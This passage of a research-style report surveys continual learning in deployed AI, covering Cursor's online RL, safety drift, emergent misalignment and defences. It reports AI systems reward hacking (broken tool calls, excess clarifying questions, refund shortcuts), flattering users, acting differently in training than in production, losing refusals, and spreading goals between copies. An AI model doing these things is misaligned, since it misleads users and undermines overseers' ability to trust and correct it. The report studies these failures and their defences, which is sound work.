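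In Fan and colleagues' study, people set the goal, the practice problems, the grading and the number of test runs. They also ruled out changes to the model's input and output layers, and to the general scale of its weights.

### The research process as a whole

Each of these systems changes one part of an AI system using a method that researchers designed. Research on new models involves working on all the parts at once and deciding which experiments are worth running. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, an early case of AI speeding up the training of its successors. AI has since taken on a much larger share of the work.

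Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings of the work by Anthropic's own models. People supervised what Claude did.

The rise is too steep to dismiss, but the exact figure depends on the raters. They come from the same company and probably share some blind spots with the model whose work they judge. They also have to decide whether Claude is leading a piece of work or helping a person who leads it.

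Claude's share of the work also doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be smaller, because Claude's part takes time and computing power, or larger, because people work faster with its help on the remaining 74%.

An outside estimate suggests that it is larger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the question with access to internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment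 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

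Judging which ideas to pursue may be the next of these tasks to shift to AI. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Anthropic had tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. In another Anthropic experiment, nine Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap in one research problem for about $18,000, while two people working for a week closed 23%. That problem came with a score, so the agents could tell at once whether an idea had worked. Much of a laboratory's research has no such score, so someone has to decide what would count as success before an agent can start.

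## What happens when a product learns from its users?

Much of a laboratory's research has no score to measure it by, but a product with many users constantly gets something like a score from them. They keep a suggestion, delete it or complain about it, and the company can turn each reaction into a reward for training the model. Cursor does this with two models: Composer, its coding agent, and Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit.

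### How Tab learns when to make a suggestion

Cursor Tab, which suggests code, runs every time a user types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the code doesn't contain enough information to predict what the programmer will do next. One remedy is a separate filter that hides suggestions the user will probably reject. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training Tab itself to make fewer such suggestions.

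In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns zero. If the user has a chance p of accepting, the average reward for making the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted gains 0.15 on average and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the best policy is to make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

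To raise the average reward, training uses a result called the policy gradient theorem:

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of the log probability of the action)

Everything on the right can be measured from users' reactions, but the average has to cover actions that the current model takes, which is why on-policy data matters. Suppose an update makes Tab stop suggesting variable names and start suggesting that users delete unused code. Records from before the update contain thousands of reactions to names but none to deletions, so Cursor can't use them to tell whether the deletions are a mistake. It has to release the new version and see how people react, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours for each training step.

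### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is harder to score, because an agent may read files and run several commands before the user sees a result. About every five hours, Cursor turns a batch of users' reactions into rewards and uses them to update the model's weights. Cursor then releases the new checkpoint if it passes tests that include the company's own benchmark, CursorBench.

Users' reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data. For example, a programmer may delete a good edit after a change of plan. The fast cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say old data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where more of it helps. On-policy data may also limit forgetting, as it did in *RL's Razor*, though that study rewarded right answers and Cursor rewards whatever users seem to like.

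Live data has another advantage over simulation. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect whether its environment is real, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

### What Cursor's results can show

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give some users one version and some another. It reports these changes:

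| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

If Cursor assigned users at random and the groups were large enough, the new version caused these differences. Such a comparison is better evidence than a rising training score. But Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and doesn't say whether the first two figures are relative changes. If they are, and if, for example, 60% of edits stayed in the code before, about 61.4% do now.

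The test also doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning from users, because it didn't include a version with the same amount of extra training in simulation. And what the test measures is close to what training rewards. If nobody notices a security hole in an edit, the edit stays in the code and counts as a success in both.

Jackson and colleagues report that Tab's new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and that users accept a 28% larger share of them. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) suggests that users accept about as many suggestions as before. If they used to accept 25 out of every 100, they would now accept about 25 out of 79, and reject 54 instead of 75. So the gain is mostly in fewer interruptions, which was the aim, and it doesn't show that Tab has become better at writing code.

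### Two reward hacks and their repairs

Composer also learned ways to increase its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative reward by sending a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail.

When Composer was likely to fail a task, it could get a higher average reward by making a broken call than by attempting the task. Suppose success gets a reward of 1, failure gets −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt gets −0.6 on average, while a broken call gets 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples, which removes the advantage.

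The second hack was harder to spot because it involved asking clarifying questions, which a good assistant does when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. A quirk in the reward meant that this incentive never reversed, however rarely Composer edited anything. The editing rate would have fallen sharply without a fix, but Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate.

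### Do real users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacks more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but users of a product are trying to get work done and will object if they can't, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

This argument holds for faults that users can see and dislike. A programmer who asks for a change and gets a fourth clarifying question will be annoyed. Even for these faults, the evidence is weaker than the argument suggests, because Cursor found the second hack by tracking Composer's editing rate. Cursor also limits its claim to cases where the reward captures what users want, and a reward hack is a case where it doesn't.

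Users can't report failures they don't notice. Kongsilp (2026) tested this in *Learning through Discernment* with small agents that worked on 30 tasks a day and trained an adapter each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Most of the experiments used a simulated online shop and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the agent's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the agent judged its own attempts with help from the user's comments, its score peaked at 52 around day 6 and fell to 5 by the end of a year.

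Kongsilp then used a separate frozen model to score users' reactions. The simulated users were now often polite about failure. When the agent bought nothing for one user, the user said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the frozen model scored this as complete success. Three of the five agents trained this way learned from one to three such failures on the first night, and by the next day they had almost stopped buying anything.

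A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five agents scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes, but the fifth agent's score collapsed after it learned from a single case in which the user politely gave up. Clear verdicts were rare, and by day 60 the other four agents' scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though their lessons were still free of bad feedback. Filtering out bad feedback can therefore leave agents with too little to learn from.

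The hardest case was a customer-service test in which customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or order. The frozen model read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Reading the reactions better couldn't have fixed this, because the customers didn't know the agent had failed. Training on true outcomes also lowered the overall score on this test, so bad feedback wasn't the only problem.

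These were small models with simulated users, and each agent had so few lessons that one mistake could ruin it. Composer learns from billions of tokens, so one misplaced thank-you would make no difference. But large batches cancel only random errors. If most programmers are pleased with code that has the same hidden flaw, training on a larger batch will still reinforce that flaw.

### When users like the fault

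Users may also see and like a behaviour that leaves them worse off. This happened in April 2025 with OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update was an ordinary release, trained partly on user feedback and then frozen, with no live loop like Cursor's. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company said this behaviour could pose risks to mental health.

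OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A useful signal can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

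| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Neither signal has changed, but at the higher weight training favours flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it had the same blind spot as the new reward. Cursor's tests share this weakness wherever they measure the reactions that Composer trains on.

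The episode also gives Cursor's argument some support, because real use exposed within days what the tests had missed. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday it had seen enough from early use and feedback to change the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But this change was sudden and rather obvious. If a loop moved the model slightly towards flattery with each checkpoint, users would have no such contrast to notice and complain about.

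OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results are good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

Live training is poorly suited to learning from long-term satisfaction. If flattering advice turns out badly a month later, a model updated every five hours could be 144 checkpoints further on, and the user's regret would be feedback on a model that has since been replaced. Cursor's frequent releases keep its training data on-policy, but they also favour feedback that arrives soon. This bias may ease as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, since people will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

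### Learning from machines in a factory

Approval matters much less in predictive maintenance, where a model uses machine data to predict when equipment will need attention, because people can check the predictions against actual failures. The feedback is still incomplete when a technician replaces a part early, since nobody finds out when it would have failed.

Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, studied continual learning at the engineering company Bosch, using data from a high-volume precision-machining process and then streaming data from machines. The main difficulty was catastrophic forgetting. Factories often can't keep all their old data for retraining, because there is too much of it or because company rules or systems don't allow it.

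The ReCL method rebuilds approximate versions of the old examples from the model's own weights and mixes them with the new data. It is a form of replay that doesn't require storing examples. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the study, explains that this is possible because ordinary training drives a network towards weights that are roughly a weighted sum of its gradients on the training examples. ReCL starts with random examples and adjusts them until their weighted gradients add up to the network's weights.

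The two-weight model shows how training data can be recovered from a model's weights. The gradient of its output with respect to the weights is the input. If the model starts at (0, 0) and trains on task A's input, (1, 1), every step moves the weights in that direction until they reach (1, 1), so the input's direction can be read from the final weights. Inputs are much harder to recover from real networks, and the reconstructions are approximate.

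Janetzky and colleagues report large gains in all their experiments, including those at Bosch, and ReCL can be added to other continual learning methods. But if a program like ReCL can rebuild training examples from a model's weights, deleting the original data doesn't fully remove it. That matters more when a product learns from a customer's private code than when it learns from machine readings.

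Some factories may not need to retrain a shared model. *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?* (2026) considers visual inspection, where new products arrive while old ones stay in production. If a detector still works for its product, the factory can leave it fixed and add another for the new product. With separate adapters, the system must identify the task before it can choose one, but factory staff usually know which product is on the line. Gradual changes within one product are harder to handle. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of inspection, warns that continual systems can accumulate errors if nobody carefully monitors changes in production.

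### Products in late 2026

Commercial use of continual learning extends beyond Cursor. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* reported in June 2026 that MVTec, a machine-vision company, had developed a continual learning feature to adapt models as production changes.

Company agents can learn from feedback too. *ESCROW* (2026) replayed feedback from a live business system in four 15-day windows of 210 cases each, and revised the agent after each one. Success on cases the process had already fixed fell from 0.857 to 0.7 when it kept no record of them, but held near 0.84 when it checked each revision against them. The agent did about as well on new cases either way. A release test like Cursor's can offer similar protection, but only for the abilities it covers, so it might miss a loss of trained refusals, for example.

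It is unclear whether Cursor's five-hour loop is still running, or on which model. In early November 2026, most of the demonstrations on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, used Grok 4.7. Cursor has been training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

Cursor's loop may never have trained one set of weights for long. *How Good is Cursor's Composer 2?* (2026) dates the first Composer to October 2025, version 1.5 to February 2026 and version 2 to March. Composer 2.5 was built on the same open model as Composer 2, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Cursor restarted from the original Kimi checkpoint, Composer 2.5 did not directly inherit what Composer 2 had learned, although Cursor could reuse the data and the repaired rewards. Frequent restarts would also avoid the slow loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found, so we can learn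 little from Cursor's results about whether a model can keep learning from its users for years.

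## Do a model's safeguards and values survive further learning?

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows. Further training on something else can weaken those refusals, as it can any other skill. Researchers call this safety drift. In the main 2026 experiments on repeated fine-tuning, unprotected models consistently became less safe, though several defences prevented most of the damage. It is much less clear whether a model's broader goals and values would also change as it learns in use.

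### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to make it comply with almost any harmful request. Ten examples that contained no toxic content but taught the model to put obedience first had a similar effect. Even ordinary training sets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which teach a model to follow everyday instructions, made both models less safe, but to a smaller degree.

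Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why further training can weaken a model's safeguards. The model may forget its safety training, as networks forget other things they have learned. Or the aims of being helpful and avoiding harm may conflict, because a dataset in which the assistant always does as it is told also teaches it to comply with harmful requests.

A product that keeps learning is trained many times, and the damage can accumulate. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained the same Llama 2 model on medicine, law and programming in turn, with 5,000 examples of each and ordinary LoRA adapters. Their safety score averages three percentages, which measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthfully it answers, and how free its answers are from bias. The score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after programming. Training on two more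 subjects, finance and science, lowered it to 24.9. The order of the first three subjects made little difference.

Order mattered much more in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026), which trained two models on programming, German summaries and science questions in all six orders and measured what share of 240 harmful requests each model carried out. On average, the share rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B. When Llama was trained on science questions first, its share rose to only 10.4% after that step, but it averaged 47.7% at the end of the two orders that put science questions last. A test of one update is therefore a poor guide to what the same data would do later in a sequence.

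Part of the change was a general shift towards answering requests of all kinds. Before training, Llama refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that look suspicious. Afterwards it refused about 12%, so the training that made it more dangerous also made it much less overcautious.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also produce bad behaviour in areas unrelated to the training data, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. When they then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it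 suggested a contract killing to a user who was tired of their husband. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

Broad misalignment is a different problem from safety drift. The models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned.

The same insecure code did not make the model misaligned elsewhere when the users in the training data asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent that the examples imply. A model that learns to plant flaws in the code of unsuspecting users may be learning to play a malicious character, who also gives malicious advice on other subjects, such as marriage. Training on bad medical advice, or on number sequences full of figures such as 666, can have the same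 effect.

The finding is relevant to products such as Cursor's Composer, where code with an unnoticed security hole counts as a success in training. But every example in the experiment was insecure, while users' feedback would reward a mix of good and bad code. The experiment doesn't show how much bad code that mix would need to produce the same result.

Later studies disagree about how common and how preventable the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It was worst in very large models, which is a concern for commercial products. In most cases, stopping the training early avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the new skill.

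Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work because, in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the habit of writing insecure code appeared before the broader misalignment but was still getting stronger as the misalignment grew. The two results are compatible if stopping early means giving up the last part of the new skill. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found none that gave clearly better alignment for the same training loss, which also suggests that keeping the model safe here means accepting less learning.

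Misalignment and recovery are hard to measure reliably. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. They reproduced the effect, but the quick recoveries reported in earlier work largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight models and thirteen datasets, reports that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in entirely different ways. The overall rate alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a model has recovered.

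### Misevolution

An agent can lose its safeguards without anyone choosing bad training data. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They looked for it in agents' weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows).

In the tests that updated model weights, models trained on programming tasks they had written themselves became steadily less safe, even though the tasks contained nothing harmful. An agent that operated a computer no longer reliably avoided phishing sites.

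Freezing a model's weights does not guarantee that its trained refusals will hold. In the memory tests, which kept the weights fixed, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model, spent three rounds repairing software and wrote down strategies that had worked. With those notes in its context window, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

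Memory can also change an agent suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved well for more than 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. This is reward hacking learned from the agent's own notes. In a related test with 40 prepared cases, researchers gave seven leading models memories written to make such shortcuts look successful. The models took the shortcuts, against the interests of users or companies, 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without the memories. The test shows how agents respond to a misleading history, but not how often one arises.

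To test tools that agents save and reuse, Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar one with a hidden danger, such as an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of attempts at the second job were unsafe, because the saved tool was flawed or the agent used it carelessly. The study had no comparison group that wrote a new tool each time, so it shows that agents write and use insecure tools, but not that saving tools makes agents less safe.

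In the workflow test, perhaps the most instructive one, an automatic search improved an agent's method for writing code by having it make three attempts and pick the best. Nothing in the new workflow would have looked dangerous to a reader, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step favored detailed answers, and a detailed answer to a harmful request is usually more harmful.

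Simple fixes helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, and adding a safety reminder to the workflow raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a later and broader assessment of AI risks, also tests for misevolution through memory and tools.

### Replaying safe behaviour

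The most direct defence against safety drift is replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into each set of 5,000 task examples. Most of the safety examples paired harmful requests with refusals, and the rest paired harmless requests with helpful answers. They compared training the model to imitate the answers in these examples with training it to keep the probabilities that the original model gave to each token of those answers.

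The table gives percentages averaged over three of the six task orders. The second figure in each pair comes from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Mistral-7B: harmful requests carried out / harmless ones refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful requests carried out / harmless ones refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 / 4.8 | 5.8 / 4.8 |
| No protection | 69.6 / 2.8 | 38.3 / 3.5 |
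| Imitating safe answers | 1.0 / 28.0 | 1.2 / 24.9 |
| Keeping the original probabilities | 46.7 / 7.9 | 4.9 / 4.5 |

Imitation almost eliminated harmful answers but made both models refuse about a quarter of these harmless requests. On a harder set, Mistral's refusals of harmless requests rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Keeping the original probabilities avoided most of the extra refusals, but this method can only preserve the safety a model already has. It therefore suits models that start out safe, as Llama did, whereas Mistral had little safety to preserve.

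Neither method changed scores on the new tasks much, so a developer who tested only those tasks would miss the extra refusals. The mix of examples in the replay set also matters. When the set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a version that combined both methods had a refusal rate 11 to 15 percentage points lower on the harder harmless requests, but it also carried out harmful requests more often, by 1 to 6 points.

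### Choosing the training examples

A developer can also leave out the training examples that most weaken a model's safeguards. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that these tend to be the examples with the largest gradients, and that training on them pulled models back towards their behaviour before safety training. Many come from tasks with very short answers, where the model would have written a paragraph but the dataset gives one word.

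For each batch of data, the method works as follows:

1. It drops examples with an unusually high or low loss.
2. It calculates the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. It trains on the examples closest to the median size, keeping a fifth of the batch.

For instance, if five examples have gradients of size 1, 4, 5, 7 and 30, the method trains on the one with size 5. The example with size 30 would have changed the model most, and the model would have learned little from the one with size 1.

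Bach and colleagues trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension in turn. The table shows the success rate of harmful requests averaged over all four stages, and task scores averaged over the last three.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded: ordinary / selected (%) | Task score: ordinary / selected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 / 10.2 | 59.1 / 60.9 |
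| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 / 18.3 | 46.5 / 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 / 6.0 | 54.2 / 58.1 |

Choosing examples at random also lowered the success rate, to 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%, so some of the gain seems to come from training on less data. The method needs no safety data and did not lower average task scores on the two Qwen models, but it takes 51% more computation. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead made all three models even safer but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

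### Constraining weights and activity together

Other defences restrict what training can change inside the model. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that protecting the weights of a layer is not enough, because the layer's output also depends on the activity that reaches it:

change in output ≈ old weights × change in activity + change in weights × old activity

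Suppose a unit that helps trigger refusals has a weight of 2 and receives an input of 3, so it outputs 6. If training elsewhere in the network reduces the input to 1, the output falls to 2 even though the weight hasn't changed.

The method therefore has two parts. The first allows only weight changes that leave a layer's output almost the same on a set of harmful prompts, much like the case in the two-weight model where training on B didn't disturb A. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks the model's activity down into separate features. Training then penalizes changes on harmful prompts in the features linked to refusal.

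After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to 52.45% of malicious prompts, averaged over three tasks. With both constraints, it gave unsafe answers to 10.81%, and its accuracy on the new tasks stayed at about 85%. Mistral was harder to protect, and its rate of unsafe answers fell from 64.45% to 24.22%. The method also worked fairly well when half of the training examples were harmful, with Llama 2 giving unsafe answers to 30.78% of prompts, compared with 82.02% without protection.

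Most of the difficulty is in preparation. The developer needs full access to the model and has to train the autoencoder, here on about 100 million tokens. Peng and colleagues tested only single rounds of fine-tuning, so it is not yet known whether the protection lasts through many rounds in a row.

### Keeping updates away from safety directions

Guo and colleagues designed SafeAnchor for sequences of updates. Like Red Hat's method, it keeps updates away from protected directions in the weights, but it protects the directions that matter for safety instead of the strongest ones. To find them, the researchers calculate the Fisher information from 500 examples of refusals and helpful answers. Their calculation includes the interactions between weights that EWC leaves out. About eight directions in each layer of the adapter account for 90% of the Fisher information.

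Removing a gradient's entire component along those directions protects safety but also blocks useful learning, so SafeAnchor keeps part of that component in layers that matter less for safety. If the two-weight model's gradient is (−4, 0) and the safety direction is (1, 1), strict removal subtracts (−2, −2) and leaves (−2, 2). Restoring a quarter of the removed part gives (−2.5, 1.5).

SafeAnchor also penalises changes to the model's answers on the safety examples. After training on each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful prompts. If refusals have fallen by more than 5%, it briefly trains the model on safety data. The table shows the results for Llama 2.

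| Method | Safety after 3 subjects | Safety after 5 subjects | Task score after 3 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapters | 43.6 | 24.9 | 62.7 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad, the best earlier method | 67.4 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 81.6 | 61.4 |

After three subjects, the method had reduced new learning by 1.3 points. Strict removal alone, without the other parts of the method, reduced it by 4.4 points and gave a lower safety score of 79.6. The remaining loss of about 2 points per subject could add up in a product that learns for years, which would go through far more than five rounds. Guo and colleagues also note that a long sequence of subjects could eventually leave no unprotected directions.

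The safety score is also incomplete because it counts refusals of harmful requests but not refusals of harmless ones, which were the main drawback of replay. A separate test of conversation quality showed no decline, which is somewhat reassuring.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado give another reason to be cautious about protecting directions in a model's internal activity. Earlier research had linked refusals to a single direction. In Mistral, this direction turned about as far when the model learned to imitate safe answers as when it had no protection. Yet the model that learned to imitate safe answers carried out 1.0% of harmful requests, while the unprotected model carried out 69.6%. A developer therefore can't tell whether a model is still safe by checking whether this direction has stayed in place.

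Researchers tested these defences in different ways, so the scores aren't comparable. All the models had between 4 and 9 billion parameters, and the researchers supplied all the training data. None of the experiments shows how well the methods would protect a leading model that learns from its users.

### Three ways values might change

Refusals are fairly easy to measure, but a developer may also care about what an agent is trying to achieve. The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways an agent's goals and values could change after release.

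The first is training on situations the developer did not choose. Before release, a company can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour, but an agent that learns on the job is trained on whatever the job rewards. The essay compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time, or salespeople who get better at manipulation. Work that lasts for weeks might also lead an agent to plan for distant outcomes and judge its actions by whether they help achieve them.

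The second route is reflection. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the term "value systematization" for a process in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person with ordinary moral intuitions might become a utilitarian, for example, and conclude that all of them were really about welfare. An agent might do something similar when:

- its goals conflict, as honesty and helpfulness sometimes do
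- its developer asks it to think about its values, as Anthropic does with Claude
- it faces a situation in which people's wishes are unclear
- it changes its mind about what exists, for instance by deciding that consciousness is an illusion after it had valued conscious welfare.

A continual learner could save such conclusions and act on them later. The result might be an improvement, such as greater concern for animals, or a disaster, such as the view that ending all life is the best way to end suffering.

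The third route is spread between copies. A goal that one copy acquires could reach the others if they share a memory or receive the same weight updates. Alex Mallen, whose work the essay draws on, argues that goals involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because an agent that has them has a reason to pass them on.

The routes could reinforce one another. An agent might pick up a bad habit while doing a task, turn it into a general goal by reflecting on it, and pass the goal to other copies of itself. The evidence covers only some of these steps.

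| Route | What people have observed | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Training on unchosen situations | Narrow training can change behaviour broadly, and users' ratings can reward flattery | Ordinary work will give a deployed agent lasting new goals |
| Reflection | Agents can save conclusions and use them in later sessions | Agents will question their highest goals, and change them as a result |
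| Spread between copies | Some chatbot personas persuaded users to copy prompts that recreate them elsewhere, and agents already share notes | Goals will spread directly through shared memory |

The first route has the strongest support, since each of its parts has happened separately. The second has the weakest, because an agent could think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The essay acknowledges that several researchers disagree with it on this point. It argues that plans contain smaller goals, and that an agent that learns to question those may go on to question the larger ones. This is plausible, but no experiment supports it.

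### Ways to keep values stable

The essay's first proposal is to repeat character training, which teaches a model the traits and values its developer wants. A company with a loop like Cursor's could do a little of this training each day before releasing the new version. The replay experiments suggest that repetition can preserve trained behaviour but can also exaggerate it. A model might become preachy, just as Mistral became overcautious. Stronger initial training might also keep an agent's values steady when it reflects on them.

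A second proposal is to limit the updates so that the agent can't drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. Choosing what to measure is difficult, because even a tiny change to the weights can transform a model, as GPT-6 Astra's edit did. A limit on changes in behaviour would be more meaningful, but it could only cover the situations someone thought to test. Memory that a developer can detach is a simpler kind of limit, because removing it restores the original agent.

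Bounds may also limit what an agent can learn. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that language models could invent whole new fields of knowledge only if their weights kept changing, and perhaps not even then. If unbounded agents turn out to be much more capable, developers will be under pressure to use them. According to the essay, companies might then keep such agents for internal research and release only tested snapshots.

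The third proposal is to keep what an agent learns in readable text, so that a person or a monitoring program could spot a worrying goal and delete it. A filter could also check the text for dangerous information. Some developers remove such information from a model's training data as a safeguard, but an agent that learns in use could acquire it later. A malicious user could supply it piece by piece, which is harder to detect than a complete dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

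The misevolution experiments show the limits of relying on readable updates. The coding agent's notes and the improved workflow were both readable, and a reviewer might well have caught a note saying that refunds earn high ratings. But the workflow looked harmless, and only a test of the whole agent revealed the problem. Readable updates make it easier to find a cause and undo it, but agents still need testing, which becomes harder when each one has its own history.

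Text also has the disadvantage of being easy to copy. An agent that stores everything it has learned in a few files could copy them to start new agents with the same personality and goals, without stealing any weights. The essay treats this as a serious risk, but a smaller one than unreadable shared memory. That seems right as long as someone reads the files and controls where the agent can send them.

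### How continual learning could make systems safer

Continual learning might also help with safety. A readable memory would give monitors something to examine besides an agent's actions and written reasoning. One reader of the essay suggested that what an agent chooses to remember could be a better sign of its values than what it says, because it is harder to fake. An agent with a full record of its past actions could also explain them better, but only if it is honest. At present, a model may have lost its earlier reasoning by the time someone asks why it did something.

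The most practical benefit would be faster correction. When an agent misbehaves in a situation nobody foresaw, its developer could retrain it on that situation straight away, which might work better than adding another line to its standing instructions. However, it is unclear whether methods that teach an agent new skills well would also teach it better values equally well.

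## How can a system that keeps changing be tested and regulated?

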